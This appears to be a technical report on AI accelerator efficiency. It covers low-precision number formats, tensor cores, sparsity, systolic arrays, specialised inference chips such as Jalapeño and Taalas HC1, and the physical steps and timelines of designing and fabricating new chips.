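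Quantization-aware training reduces the damage by rounding the weights during training, so that the model adapts to the rounding. It doesn't reduce the computing needed for training, because the multiplications still use longer numbers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method in the later stages of training, rounding the expert weights to FP4 and then converting them to FP8 for the calculations.

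Developers usually shorten only part of a model. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) lists what several released models do:

- OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its expert weights in MXFP4 but leaves attention, the embeddings and the output layer in longer formats.
- Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 4-bit integers for most of its experts and BF16 for nearly everything else.
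- DeepSeek's 4-bit model uses FP4 for most of its experts and FP8 for most other parameters.

Experts take up most of the memory in mixture-of-experts models and have relatively few outliers, so storing their weights in fewer bits saves a lot of memory with little loss of accuracy.

Using 4-bit multipliers requires both weights and activations to be 4-bit. NVIDIA provides a version of Nemotron 3 Ultra that uses 4-bit weights and activations on its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. On the older Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, the same weights run with 16-bit activations.

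*VR-SparseQuant* (2026) cut DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's activations from 8 bits to 4 so that the model could use the faster FP4 units of Vera Rubin, a newer NVIDIA platform. The converted model, which also used structured sparsity, beat the original on two of four benchmarks. Using 4-bit activations therefore looks feasible, though it is less well established than storing weights in 4 bits.

### Formats below 4 bits

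A ternary weight can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Multiplying a number by a ternary weight amounts to adding, subtracting or skipping that number. A model with 20 billion ternary weights would fit in about 4 GB, compared with about 11 GB in NVFP4.

*Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) reviews the main experiments. The Spectra project trained ternary models of up to 3.9 billion parameters from scratch. ParetoQ compared formats of 1 to 4 bits on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It got better results by spending about 90% of the training budget in full precision and reducing the precision of the weights only at the end. Models with 2 bits or fewer needed more tokens to reach their best performance. Ternary weights can reduce the resources needed to run a model, but producing them this way leaves most of the training compute unchanged.

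The largest ternary model among these sources is Maple, a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model from the company DeepGrove that uses about 1 billion parameters per token (*Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, 2026). Maple is less than a twentieth the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra. *QuEST* achieved stable training with 1-bit weights and activations, but 4 bits did better in its own comparison.

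Kumar and colleagues' formula suggests why weights might be shortened further if nothing else is. If only the weights are short, the effective number of parameters is *N*(1 − e^(−*P*/γ)), without the cube. For a fixed amount of memory, *N* is proportional to 1/*P*, so the effective size is proportional to (1 − e^(−*P*/γ))/*P*, which keeps rising as *P* falls. By this formula, a larger model with shorter weights would always be better, though it would need more arithmetic. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula for very short weights. But Kumar and colleagues tested nothing below 3 bits, so their formula is a reason to try shorter weights, not evidence that they work.

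The chips used in these experiments support number formats only down to 4 bits. Blackwell's tensor cores accept block-scaled formats of 8, 6 and 4 bits, and the 6-bit ones run no faster than the 8-bit ones. AMD's CDNA4 chips have instructions for stochastic rounding to FP4, and *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) covers a 4-bit format for Huawei's chips. Ternary weights save memory and bandwidth on chips like these, but the chip must convert them to a longer format before multiplying.

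### How quickly formats spread, and how many halvings remain

Most developers take years to start training with a new number format after chips support it. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) examined 837 notable AI models and identified the training format of 272. FP16 and BF16 each gained early users within two years, reached half of models after about three, and became the default within five. Based on that pattern, Epoch AI expected FP8 to become standard by around 2028, possibly followed by 4-bit training.

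If adoption of 4-bit training is counted from NVIDIA's September 2025 paper, half of new models would use it by about 2028 and most by 2030. It might take longer, since many developers have yet to adopt FP8. Epoch AI found that early adopters tend to train unusually large models, so the share of computing done in 4 bits could grow faster than the share of models that use it. NVIDIA's 4-bit training went from a model with 12 billion parameters to one with 550 billion in nine months. Many leading companies don't disclose their formats, so the pace of adoption at the frontier is uncertain.

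Training will probably not go below 4 bits, though it could halve once more to 2. Even 4-bit training still needs higher precision for sensitive layers, and no one has demonstrated large-scale training with 2-bit multiplications. Developers who train in 8 bits can still move to 4, but the speedup so far has been much less than twofold.

For running trained models, the number of bits stored per weight can be halved one or two more times from 4. Ternary weights would provide about 1.3 halvings, and single-bit weights would provide two. The bit width of the arithmetic can probably be halved at most once from 4, because activations, not just weights, would need fewer bits.

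## What do tensor cores, sparsity and specialised dataflows add?

Shorter numbers reduce the energy needed for multiplication, but a general-purpose processor uses most of its energy handling instructions and fetching numbers. Tensor cores perform many multiplications per instruction, so each multiplication requires less energy for instruction handling. Specialised dataflows reduce the fetching, and structured sparsity skips some of the multiplications.

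### The cost of an instruction

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it into signals that control its circuits, and fetch the numbers. This overhead can use far more energy than the arithmetic. *[Read Paper] Domain-Specific Hardware*, singularitykchen's blog notes on a paper about specialised chips, gives an example. Adding two 32-bit integers takes 0.063 picojoules in a 28 nm circuit, but running an add instruction on a 28 nm ARM processor takes over 250 picojoules, about 4,000 times as much.

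Dally (2023), in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*, put the overhead on a GPU at 30 picojoules per instruction. He compared four instructions, each doing more arithmetic than the last. The energy figures are again for a 45 nm process.

| Instruction | What it does | Arithmetic (picojoules) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Total per multiplication (picojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | one 16-bit multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 2,000% | 31.5 |
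| HDP4A | four 16-bit multiplications, added together | 6 | 500% | 9 |
| HMMA | a small 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 | 27% | 2.2 |
| IMMA | a small 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 19% | about 0.4 |

Dally's slide gives 22% and 16% for the last two instructions. These appear to be shares of the total energy, whereas his first two percentages are relative to the arithmetic alone, so the last two are recalculated in the table to match. The last column is based on an assumed 64 multiplications for HMMA and about 530 for IMMA, the number of 8-bit multiplications with 32-bit additions that 160 picojoules could power.

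### Sixty-four multiplications in one instruction

A tensor core computes *D* = *AB* + *C*, where all four letters are small matrices. If they are 4×4, the top-left entry of the result is

*d*₁₁ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₁ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₁ + *a*₁₃*b*₃₁ + *a*₁₄*b*₄₁ + *c*₁₁

which takes four multiplications and four additions. There are 16 entries, so the whole job takes 64 of each. The first tensor cores, in 2017, did all of this in a single clock cycle, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

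A GPU without tensor cores would need 64 HFMA instructions for the same job. Together they would fetch 192 operands, three each, and use 64 × 31.5 = 2,016 picojoules. The matrix instruction fetches each of the 48 entries of *A*, *B* and *C* once and uses 140 picojoules. This is a 14-fold reduction in energy with no change in number format or manufacturing process. It is close to the factor of 12.5 that Dally attributed to complex instructions in his breakdown of the H100's gain over the K20X.

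Larger matrices allow still more multiplications per operand. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications but only 3*n*² operands, so going from 4×4 to 16×16 raises this ratio from 1.3 to 5.3. Later generations of tensor cores accept larger matrices.

This source of improvement is nearly used up, however. Removing all the overhead from an HMMA instruction would cut its energy from 140 to 110 picojoules, a gain of 1.27×. For IMMA the gain would be 1.19×. Shorter number formats create some new room for improvement. If the arithmetic in an IMMA-sized instruction fell to 40 picojoules and the overhead stayed at 30, the overhead would be significant again, and designers would need to make the instruction larger to get the full benefit of the shorter numbers. But larger instructions would mainly preserve the gains from number formats and add little to them.

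By the same arithmetic, a fully specialised chip that needed no instructions would use only about a fifth less energy per operation than a GPU running matrix instructions. Dally expects any technique that works in a specialised accelerator to end up in GPUs.

### Structured sparsity

Developers can prune a trained model by setting its smallest weights to zero, and multiplying by zero is wasted work. Skipping zeros efficiently is hard because a chip has to keep track of where they are, and some of its multipliers run out of work before others. In his 2022 slides, Dally called saving energy this way "surprisingly difficult". He judged that two research accelerators designed to skip irregularly placed zeros, EIE (2016) and SCNN (2017), had made only marginal gains for the whole system.

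Structured sparsity makes the zeros follow a regular pattern. In the 2:4 pattern, which NVIDIA introduced with the A100, at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero. Suppose four weights are 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.4, and the matching activations are 2, 5, 3 and 1. The chip stores only 0.9 and −0.4, each with a 2-bit label for its position. It uses the labels to select the first and fourth activations and computes 0.9 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 1.4, which takes two multiplications instead of four. Every group of four needs the same number of multiplications, so the multipliers finish together and peak throughput doubles.

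Pruning also saves memory, but it saves a smaller share in shorter formats. Four 16-bit weights take 64 bits, and the compressed version takes 36, or 56% as much. With 4-bit weights, the compressed version would take 12 bits instead of 16, or 75% as much. This may be why the sparse FP4 mode on Blackwell GPUs uses a different pattern. It keeps two of the four adjacent pairs in every eight values, so one label covers two values.

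Real workloads rarely get the doubled speed. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports that when a B200 ran Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, sparse multiplication was nearly twice as fast as dense multiplication if the chip processed many tokens at once. With few tokens, the extra work of handling the sparse format cancelled much of the gain, and sparse multiplication was sometimes slower.

The results on AMD hardware are worse. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) tested a language model's linear layers on the MI300A. The median speedup from sparse multiplication was 1.06×, even when the software compressed the weights once and reused them. Sparse multiplication was clearly faster than dense in 19 to 21 of the 43 tests and clearly slower in 9 to 12. When the software compressed the weights for every call, dense multiplication was faster in all 43 tests.

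That study also measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token. Setting the two smallest weights in every four to zero, without retraining, raised perplexity from 6.39 to 231. The pruning routine in AMD's software library raised it to 10,418, a level at which the output is close to random text.

Retraining recovers some of this loss, but apparently not enough for demanding tasks. *SlideSparse* (2026) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Qwen3 models in the same way with no zeros, two zeros in every eight weights (6:8), or the 2:4 pattern. The 6:8 models kept much more of their reasoning accuracy than the 2:4 models. But GPUs have no hardware for the 6:8 pattern, so a 6:8 model ordinarily runs no faster than a dense one. *SlideSparse* proposes a way to run such patterns on 2:4 hardware, though skipping a quarter of the multiplications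 can raise speed by at most a third.

Shorter number formats are an alternative to sparsity, since they can also double peak throughput. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026) compares the two. On Blackwell, sparse FP4 ran 1.4 times as fast as dense NVFP4, but the pruned models did not regain usable reasoning accuracy with the amount of retraining that was feasible in the study. Perplexity made the retrained models look better than they were, so earlier studies that relied on it may have been too optimistic.

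The study also found that Hadamard transforms, which make 4-bit formats more accurate, usually make sparsity perform worse by comparison. If a group holds one outlier and fifteen zeros, a chip can drop half the numbers and lose nothing. After the transform spreads the outlier evenly across the group, dropping half the numbers loses half the information. Developers therefore can't simply multiply the gains from 4-bit numbers and sparsity, as Dally's list of factors does for peak throughput.

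Public figures on how often developers use 2:4 sparsity are hard to find. NVIDIA has supported it in every GPU generation since the A100, and AMD and Meta have added it to their own chips. But researchers were still asking in 2026 whether it was worthwhile, which suggests that few production models use it.

NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs instead use what the technology site ServeTheHome calls adaptive sparsity, skipping near-zero values while the model runs. NVIDIA claims that most models need no changes or fine-tuning. It also applies the technique to attention scores, which determine how much each token draws on the others. Many of these scores are tiny, so dropping them should do less harm than dropping weights.

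Sparsity promises a smaller gain on Rubin than before. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives Rubin's FP4 peak as 50,000 trillion operations per second with sparsity. The dense peak is 35,000 trillion, so sparsity raises peak throughput by a factor of at most 1.43. *VR-SparseQuant* reports mixed benchmark scores, so it is still unclear whether sparsity will become useful for running large models on Rubin. Past results are a reason to discount the sparse peak until more models have used sparsity.

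### Systolic arrays and data reuse

A systolic array is a grid of simple cells, each with a multiplier and an adder. Google's TPUs use one, as does Jalapeño, an inference chip that OpenAI announced in 2026. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes the chip's dataflow as weight-stationary, which means the weights stay in place while the input data streams through.

The array works as follows:

1. Each cell loads one weight and keeps it.
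2. Activations enter from the left and move one cell to the right on each clock cycle.
3. Each cell multiplies the passing activation by its weight, adds the result to a running total that arrives from the cell above, and passes the total down.
4. Finished totals come out at the bottom.

The chip reads each activation from memory once, but a whole row of cells uses it. To count the savings, suppose the array has *n* rows and *n* columns and processes *T* tokens before it loads new weights. It reads *n*² weights and *Tn* activations, and it performs *Tn*² multiplications. The number of memory reads per multiplication is therefore

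(*n*² + *Tn*) / *Tn*² = 1/*T* + 1/*n*

Without reuse, every multiplication needs two reads, one for the weight and one for the activation. Reuse with *n* = 128 and *T* = 1,024 cuts this to 0.0088 reads per multiplication, or one for every 114 multiplications.

The value of this depends on which memory the numbers come from. For a 32-bit read, Dally puts a larger on-chip memory at 50 picojoules, between the 5 for a small one and the 640 for off-chip memory. For 16-bit numbers, adding 1.5 picojoules for the arithmetic gives these totals per multiplication:

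| Source of the numbers | Without reuse (picojoules) | With reuse (picojoules) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small on-chip memory | 6.5 | 1.5 | 4× |
| Large on-chip memory | 51.5 | 1.7 | 30× |
| Off-chip memory | 641.5 | 4.3 | 149× |

The calculation leaves out the energy of passing numbers between cells and writing the results. The savings are also relative to a chip with no reuse, whereas GPUs already reuse numbers through tensor cores and on-chip memory. Improving the dataflow on a chip that already has a good one saves much less energy. Dally's slides report a 43% improvement in energy efficiency from dataflows that reuse numbers at several levels of memory. NVIDIA's researchers found this improvement by exploring designs for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with a configurable accelerator generator called MAGNet. The number and size of the memory levels could vary, so automated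 researchers could run this kind of search in simulation.

Reuse is low when there are few tokens. If a chip writes one answer for one user, *T* is 1 and the formula gives slightly more than one read per multiplication, however large the array is, so the chip has to wait for its weights.

Large arrays also waste cells when a matrix doesn't divide evenly into them. A weight matrix with 130 columns needs two passes through a 128-column array, and the second pass uses only two columns, so about half of the array's capacity goes unused. A 32-column array would need five passes but would use 81% of its capacity. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and the startup Etched's chips. OpenAI made its Jalapeño chip support smaller matrices to avoid this problem.

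### A chip for inference in general

Jalapeño is specialised for running language models but not for any particular one. It can be compared fairly cleanly with NVIDIA's Rubin because their compute dies are similar in size and use the same process node. The second version of Jalapeño peaks at 13,400 trillion 4-bit operations per second and is rated at 700 watts. One Rubin die peaks at 17,500 trillion without sparsity and is rated at 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño's peak throughput per watt is therefore between 2% lower and 26% higher than Rubin's, which is consistent with the small gain from removing overhead expected from the instruction table.

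The difference in delivered throughput is larger. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than the best public results for Vera Rubin, even though only the NVIDIA system used a technique that predicts several tokens at once. For a single user, Jalapeño generated over 700 tokens per second with DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model. Shan and colleagues attribute the performance mainly to less data movement and shorter fixed delays. For example, each group of cores has its own nearby slice of off-chip memory. The simulated Galileo design got its advantage over the A100 in a similar way.

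These results need some caution. OpenAI supplied the numbers, and Shan and colleagues watched the tests in its laboratory but did not run their full suite. The tests used single requests with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, which are easier to optimise for than long, many-step AI agent sessions. OpenAI has only engineering samples so far and plans to increase production gradually during 2027.

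OpenAI chose not to use separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers. This specialisation could raise throughput considerably, as Sankaralingam argues, but an operator would have to decide in advance how many of each chip to buy. The mix of reading and writing has changed as chatbots gave way to reasoning models and then to agents. With one type of chip, OpenAI can shift capacity between the two tasks when the mix changes again.

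In December 2025, NVIDIA agreed to license inference technology from the startup Groq for a reported $20 billion, and by August 2026 a rack of Groq-based chips was in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Groq's chips rely heavily on memory built into the chip, which they can read much faster than off-chip memory.

### Chips for one architecture or one model

Other companies have gone further and built assumptions about the model into the hardware. Etched designs chips for the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, as Schilling describes in *Etched und der spezialisierte KI-Chip*. These chips can run new transformers but would lose much of their value if developers moved to another architecture.

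James (2026), in *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*, describes a plan to fix part of the architecture of Google's Gemini models in silicon. Google's engineers project that the unfinished chip will produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the company's latest TPUs. An earlier version of the project would have fixed Gemini's weights as well, so Google seems to have given up some efficiency to keep the ability to update the model.

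The Canadian startup Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip. Its first chip, HC1, runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) explains that the chip holds the weights in read-only memory, whose contents are set during manufacture. The company says a single transistor can store a 4-bit weight and multiply by it. A separate, rewritable memory holds the numbers that change as the model runs. The chip has 53 billion transistors on an 815 mm² die, uses a 6 nm process and draws about 200 watts.

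Taalas measured 17,000 tokens per second for a single user on its HC1 chip. A conventional chip would have to read every weight for each token. Even at 3 bits per weight, this would take about 51 trillion bytes per second, 15 times the H100's memory bandwidth. HC1 avoids these reads because its weights never move.

SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) repeats Taalas's claim that HC1 is 73 times as fast as NVIDIA's H200 at a tenth of the power. That comparison favours HC1 because it measures speed per user. A GPU can read its weights once and use them for many users at the same time, so its total output is much higher than its speed for one user. HC1 also trades some accuracy for speed. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's announcement, Bajic acknowledges that the chip's mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights makes the model somewhat worse than the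 GPU version. The next generation will use standard 4-bit formats.

There is no measured result for a large model yet. Taalas's figure of about 12,000 tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 comes from a simulation, as Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* notes. The second-generation chip should hold about 20 billion parameters, so a model with a trillion parameters would need about 50 chips. Each chip would hold different weights, so each would presumably need its own masks, the templates that factories use to print patterns on silicon.

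### What happens when the model changes

A new model makes existing Taalas chips obsolete, although customers can make small adjustments with low-rank adapters, small extra matrices that modify a model's behaviour. Taalas has tried to make replacement cheap by changing only two of the chip's more than 100 layers from one model to the next. The company says it can go from a finished model to working cards in two months. It also says training a model costs about 100 times as much as ordering customised chips for it in reasonable volumes.

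The cost of obsolescence depends on how long each model stays in use. If a customer would keep a GPU for five years but replaces a fixed-weight chip after one, the fixed-weight chip must do about five times as much work per year for each dollar of purchase price to break even. Bajic claims that HC1 is nearly 10 times faster than the best alternative and costs 20 times less to build. If that held for large models, short-lived chips could still be a bargain. Independent tests on a large model would largely settle this, and such a product became more likely when AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy Taalas. But LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) reported in November that it was still unclear how AMD would combine the technology with its other products.

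Faster AI research would make fixed-weight chips less attractive. A GPU can run an improved model the day its training ends, but a fixed-weight design needs newly manufactured chips for each improvement. If those chips take two months to arrive and a model stays current for a year, they are up to date for ten months. If automated researchers cut the time a model stays current to four months, the chips would be up to date for only two.

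## Which steps in making a new AI chip still need physical trials?

Engineers do most of the work of developing a new accelerator on computers, but they need a factory to make the chip and finished chips to find the faults that their computer models missed. *Defying Moore* gives about 18 months as the typical time from writing the hardware description code to bring-up, when engineers first get a manufactured chip running. This excludes the earlier choice of an architecture and later volume production.

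| Step | What engineers do | Rough time | What it mainly waits on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture search | Compare arrangements of multipliers, memory and wiring in simulators | Up to weeks per detailed simulation | Computation |
| Hardware description code | Write out what every circuit does on each clock cycle | Months | People |
| Verification | Search the code for faults | About half of project time | People and computation |
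| Physical layout | Place the circuits and route the wires | Months, overlapping with verification | Computation and people |
| Tape-out and masks | Send off the design and have masks made | Weeks | Factory |
| Fabrication | Print and etch the wafers | 3–4 months | Factory |
| Packaging and bring-up | Join the chip to its memory, then test it with real software | Months | Factory and people |
| Volume production | Make chips in quantity and install them | Many months | Factory |

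### The schedule of a recent chip

We can check the 18-month figure against Jalapeño, OpenAI's inference chip, because OpenAI and outside analysts have published most of its dates. OpenAI (2026) says the chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for an advanced custom chip. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start from when OpenAI began hiring the team. Peddie's *OpenAI's Jalapeño* gives a tape-out date of November 2025, which fits both counts. The other dates come mainly from ServeTheHome's notes on OpenAI's conference talk and the company's announcement.

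| Milestone | Date |
|---|---|
| First hires | Mid-2024 |
| Architecture concept | Late 2024 |
| Start of the nine-month count | About February 2025 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| First chips run a coding model | Early 2026 |
| Samples reach target speed and power in the lab | By June 2026 |
| First use for customers | Planned for late 2026 |
| Larger volumes | 2027 |

OpenAI had a working chip about a year after initial design, compared with the typical 18 months. It had help from Broadcom, an experienced chip company that turned the design into silicon, and from its own AI models, which sped up parts of the design work.

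If OpenAI meets its target, the chip will enter use about 13 months after tape-out, compared with nine months of design before tape-out. The plan has already slipped. OpenAI had pushed internally for a launch in the second quarter of 2026 but then had to settle for the third at the earliest, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware. By June, the company was planning to serve customers "later this year", according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

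Fabrication takes only about four of the 13 months. The rest is spent on packaging, testing, fixing faults, adapting software, and building boards and racks. Some of this is intellectual work that AI could speed up, but engineers can't finish it without the chips.

### From architecture to layout

Once architects have settled on an arrangement, engineers describe it in a hardware description language, which looks like a programming language but specifies circuits. For example, one line might set a register, which is a small store for one number, to the sum of two others on every clock cycle. Software then translates the code into logic gates.

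Layout software gives each gate a position and connects the gates with wires. Every signal has to reach the next register before the next clock cycle begins, which gives it 0.59 nanoseconds at Jalapeño's clock speed of 1.7 GHz. If a signal arrives late, engineers can move gates closer together or rewrite the code to split the calculation over two cycles. They repeat this many times, but each attempt needs only computers and the manufacturer's data on its transistors and wires.

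### How accurate simulators are

An architect's simulator doesn't reproduce every gate, so its estimates can be wrong. *Defying Moore* gives one of the few published comparisons of estimates with real hardware, although the estimates come from a simple formula rather than a detailed simulator. The researchers tested the formula's predictions of the A100's speedup over the V100 on both complete AI models and individual types of operation.

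| Type of operation | Measured speedup | Predicted speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Limited by memory bandwidth | 1.6–1.7× | 1.7× |
| Large matrix multiplications | 2.2–2.5× | 2.6× |
| Small matrix multiplications | 1.2–1.4× | 1.6× |

For the complete models, the formula overestimated the gain by a median of 13%. It never underestimated the gain, probably because it left out delays on real chips. A cycle-by-cycle simulator should capture more of these delays, particularly for small operations.

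A 10–20% error in a simulator's speed estimate is harmless when an architect is deciding whether to pursue an idea that would double a chip's speed, but it matters more for an automated search that accumulates many gains of a few percent each. A program that tries thousands of designs and keeps the best will tend to select those whose speed the simulator overestimates. Automated researchers would therefore need to check their best candidates with slower, more detailed simulations, and to correct the simulator whenever a real chip became available.

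### What emulation adds and misses

Once engineers have written the hardware description code, they can test the design itself instead of an approximation. Simulating the code in software shows exactly what the logic does, but it is extremely slow for a large chip. An emulator runs the same logic much faster on FPGAs (chips with rewirable circuits) or other specialised hardware, so programmers can start developing the chip's software before the factory makes the chip.

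Emulators are still slower than the finished chip. An emulator that ran a million clock cycles per second would take 28 minutes to reproduce one second of Jalapeño's operation. A fault that appeared once an hour on the real chip would take 71 days on average to appear on the emulator. Engineers can use more emulators to test different cases at once, but this doesn't help with a fault that appears only after a long unbroken run.

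An emulator also uses its own transistors and wires, so it can't measure the new chip's power use, temperature or maximum clock speed. Engineers calculate these from the manufacturer's models, then check these calculations during bring-up. In August 2026, months after the first Jalapeño chips arrived, OpenAI's engineers still planned to raise the clock speed from 1.70 to 1.80 GHz, according to Tom's Hardware.

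Some faults arise only when correct parts interact. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can fail under real operating conditions even if every block of the chip passes its tests and software starts up in emulation. Hardware, firmware and power management may each rely on unwritten assumptions about the others.

### How often the first version works

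First-silicon success means the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. In a survey reported in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips achieved it, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most needed several versions. From 2010 to 2020, the rate was between 30% and 33%, except in 2018, when it was 26%, according to Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*.

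Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports 320 custom-chip respondents, so 5% is only about 16 people. In 2024 the organisers changed how they recruited participants, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable. The 2026 survey also attracted many people who work on processors and AI accelerators, and such complex chips may fail more often. If they do, the survey exaggerates the industry-wide decline, but this mix of respondents makes the low success rate more relevant to accelerators.

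Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports an especially sharp decline in first-silicon success among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own. These include the large cloud companies, which are among the main designers of new accelerators.

More computing could prevent some of these failures. Logic errors remain a major reason for making a new version of a chip, and engineers could in principle find any of them before tape-out by running the right test. Engineers already use AI to write tests and trace faults, though Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that only 9% of participants describe it as broadly integrated into their verification work. Power, clocking and timing problems are also common causes, but they depend partly on how the manufactured transistors behave, so better testing of the code would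 catch fewer of them.

### What another version costs

Each physical trial of a new chip version needs new masks. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated a few years ago that a complete set cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at process nodes from 90 nm to 45 nm, over $1 million at 28 nm, and over $10 million at 7 nm. It expected the cost to approach $40 million at 3 nm. Engineers can sometimes correct a fault by changing only the wiring, which lets them reuse the masks for the transistors. Taalas uses the same approach to adapt its chips to each new AI model, changing two layers.

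A 3 nm mask set costs about $40 million, which may be prohibitive for a company that makes few chips. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*, the lithography specialist Harry Levinson gives the example of new electronics for the US Air Force's 19 B-2 bombers. The mask set would cost about $2 million per aircraft. Spread over a million accelerators, it would cost $40 per chip, which is trivial for a product that sells for thousands of dollars.

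Masks are also a small part of the cost of developing a chip. The consultancy IBS estimates that designing a large 2 nm chip costs $725 million, and a $40 million mask set is equal to about 6% of that. However, TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that the estimate is for a company with no earlier designs to reuse, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* suggests that it covers several related chips. For a successful accelerator company, the delay from making a new version matters more than the cost of the masks.

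### Time in the factory

Fabrication has slowed as processes have become more complex. SemiAnalysis put fabrication time at about three months for TSMC's 5 nm process and much longer for its 3 nm process, which exposes each wafer to extreme ultraviolet light 30–35 times. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* predicted that the 3 nm process would take well over 1,000 steps. TSMC planned to start 3 nm production in the second half of 2022, but its chief executive told investors to expect no revenue from it until early 2023 because the wafers would take so long to finish.

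Fabricating a 2 nm chip typically takes 120 days, according to *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025). A chip that went through three full versions would therefore spend almost a year in fabrication, so even a few physical trials can cause long delays. Developing a new process takes even longer, because it needs 8 to 12 rounds of wafers that must run one after another.

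The wait may get shorter. Rapidus, a new Japanese chip manufacturer, promises to make 2 nm chips in 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders, by processing wafers one at a time at every step. At 15 days per version, three versions would take 45 days. Rapidus plans to begin mass production in 2027, so it has yet to show that it can do this for large, complex chips in useful numbers. Still, its plan is some evidence that much of the 120 days is not physically necessary.

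### Training runs as experiments

Research on number formats needs even fewer wafers than other chip design. Researchers need to know how much circuitry a new format saves and how well models work with it. They can measure the circuitry by laying out a multiplier in design software and checking its area, and they test how well models work by training them in the new format.

Testing a number format doesn't require a chip that supports it. AMD's researchers tested MXFP4 on chips without 4-bit hardware. Their software rounded each number to a value that MXFP4 can represent, then multiplied in a longer format. This produces essentially the same rounding errors as a 4-bit chip would, although training runs no faster. *Defying Moore* treats the benefits of shorter formats as independent of the manufacturing process.

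Each of the three matrix multiplications in training, one forward and two backward, takes about two operations per parameter for every token. The total amount of computing is therefore

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 400 trillion operations per second. The table applies this rate to three 4-bit training experiments, as if the researchers had run them on 1,000 H100s. For the largest model, it counts only the 55 billion parameters that each token uses.

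| Training run | Operations | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | 1.4 days |
| 12 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 21 days |
| 550 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 193 days |

Even the 12-billion-parameter run would take much less time than making a 2 nm chip. A company with ten times as many GPUs can also test ten formats at once, without waiting for a mask.

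Computing power is the constraint instead. Small experiments can mislead, as the shifting rankings of 4-bit recipes showed, and larger ones use GPUs that could otherwise serve customers or run other research. Adding GPUs can shorten a training run only so far, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Automated researchers could therefore propose new formats much faster than they could test them at full scale.

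If existing chips support a successful format, developers can use it as soon as their software is ready. Otherwise they have to wait for the next chip to include the new multipliers. Designing and manufacturing that chip takes about two years, compared with three weeks for the training run that tested the format.

### Where design waits for process engineers

The simulators and layout tools need accurate information about the manufacturing process. Manufacturers supply design rules, which set limits such as the minimum distance between two wires, and models of how fast the transistors switch. Engineers have measured all of this on real wafers for an established process, but the manufacturer may still be revising the rules and models for a new one while the chip designers work.

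A design for a new node must also wait until the manufacturing process is ready. Manufacturers usually begin risk production, making chips before the process is fully proven, about a year before volume production. Architects can work during that time, but designing faster would not make the process ready sooner.

Some moves to a new manufacturing process require less redesign than others. TSMC let customers manufacture their 7 nm designs on its 6 nm process with the same design tools and die size. The 6 nm process used fewer masks, which improved yield, the share of chips that work. But customers who wanted its higher transistor density had to make a new layout. Moving to a process with different transistors or design rules requires even more rework.

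Memory can delay a design even when the processor uses an established node. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on a base die. An architect can reduce how often a chip reads from memory, but making the memory itself faster requires work by memory manufacturers' process engineers. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #3 nm* relays a report that the manufacturer SK hynix decided to make its HBM4 base die on TSMC's 3 nm process instead of 5 nm. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip uses 216 GB of HBM4, so its schedule depended on process work outside OpenAI's control.

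Packaging connects the processor to the memory stacks through thousands of fine wires. The parts expand by different amounts as they heat up, which can bend the package or break its connections. Engineers can simulate this for familiar materials, but they need physical tests for new ones. A better architecture is also of little use if the manufacturer lacks the capacity to package it. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* describes an expansion that covers both CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging processors with HBM, and 2 nm production at five facilities in its first year.

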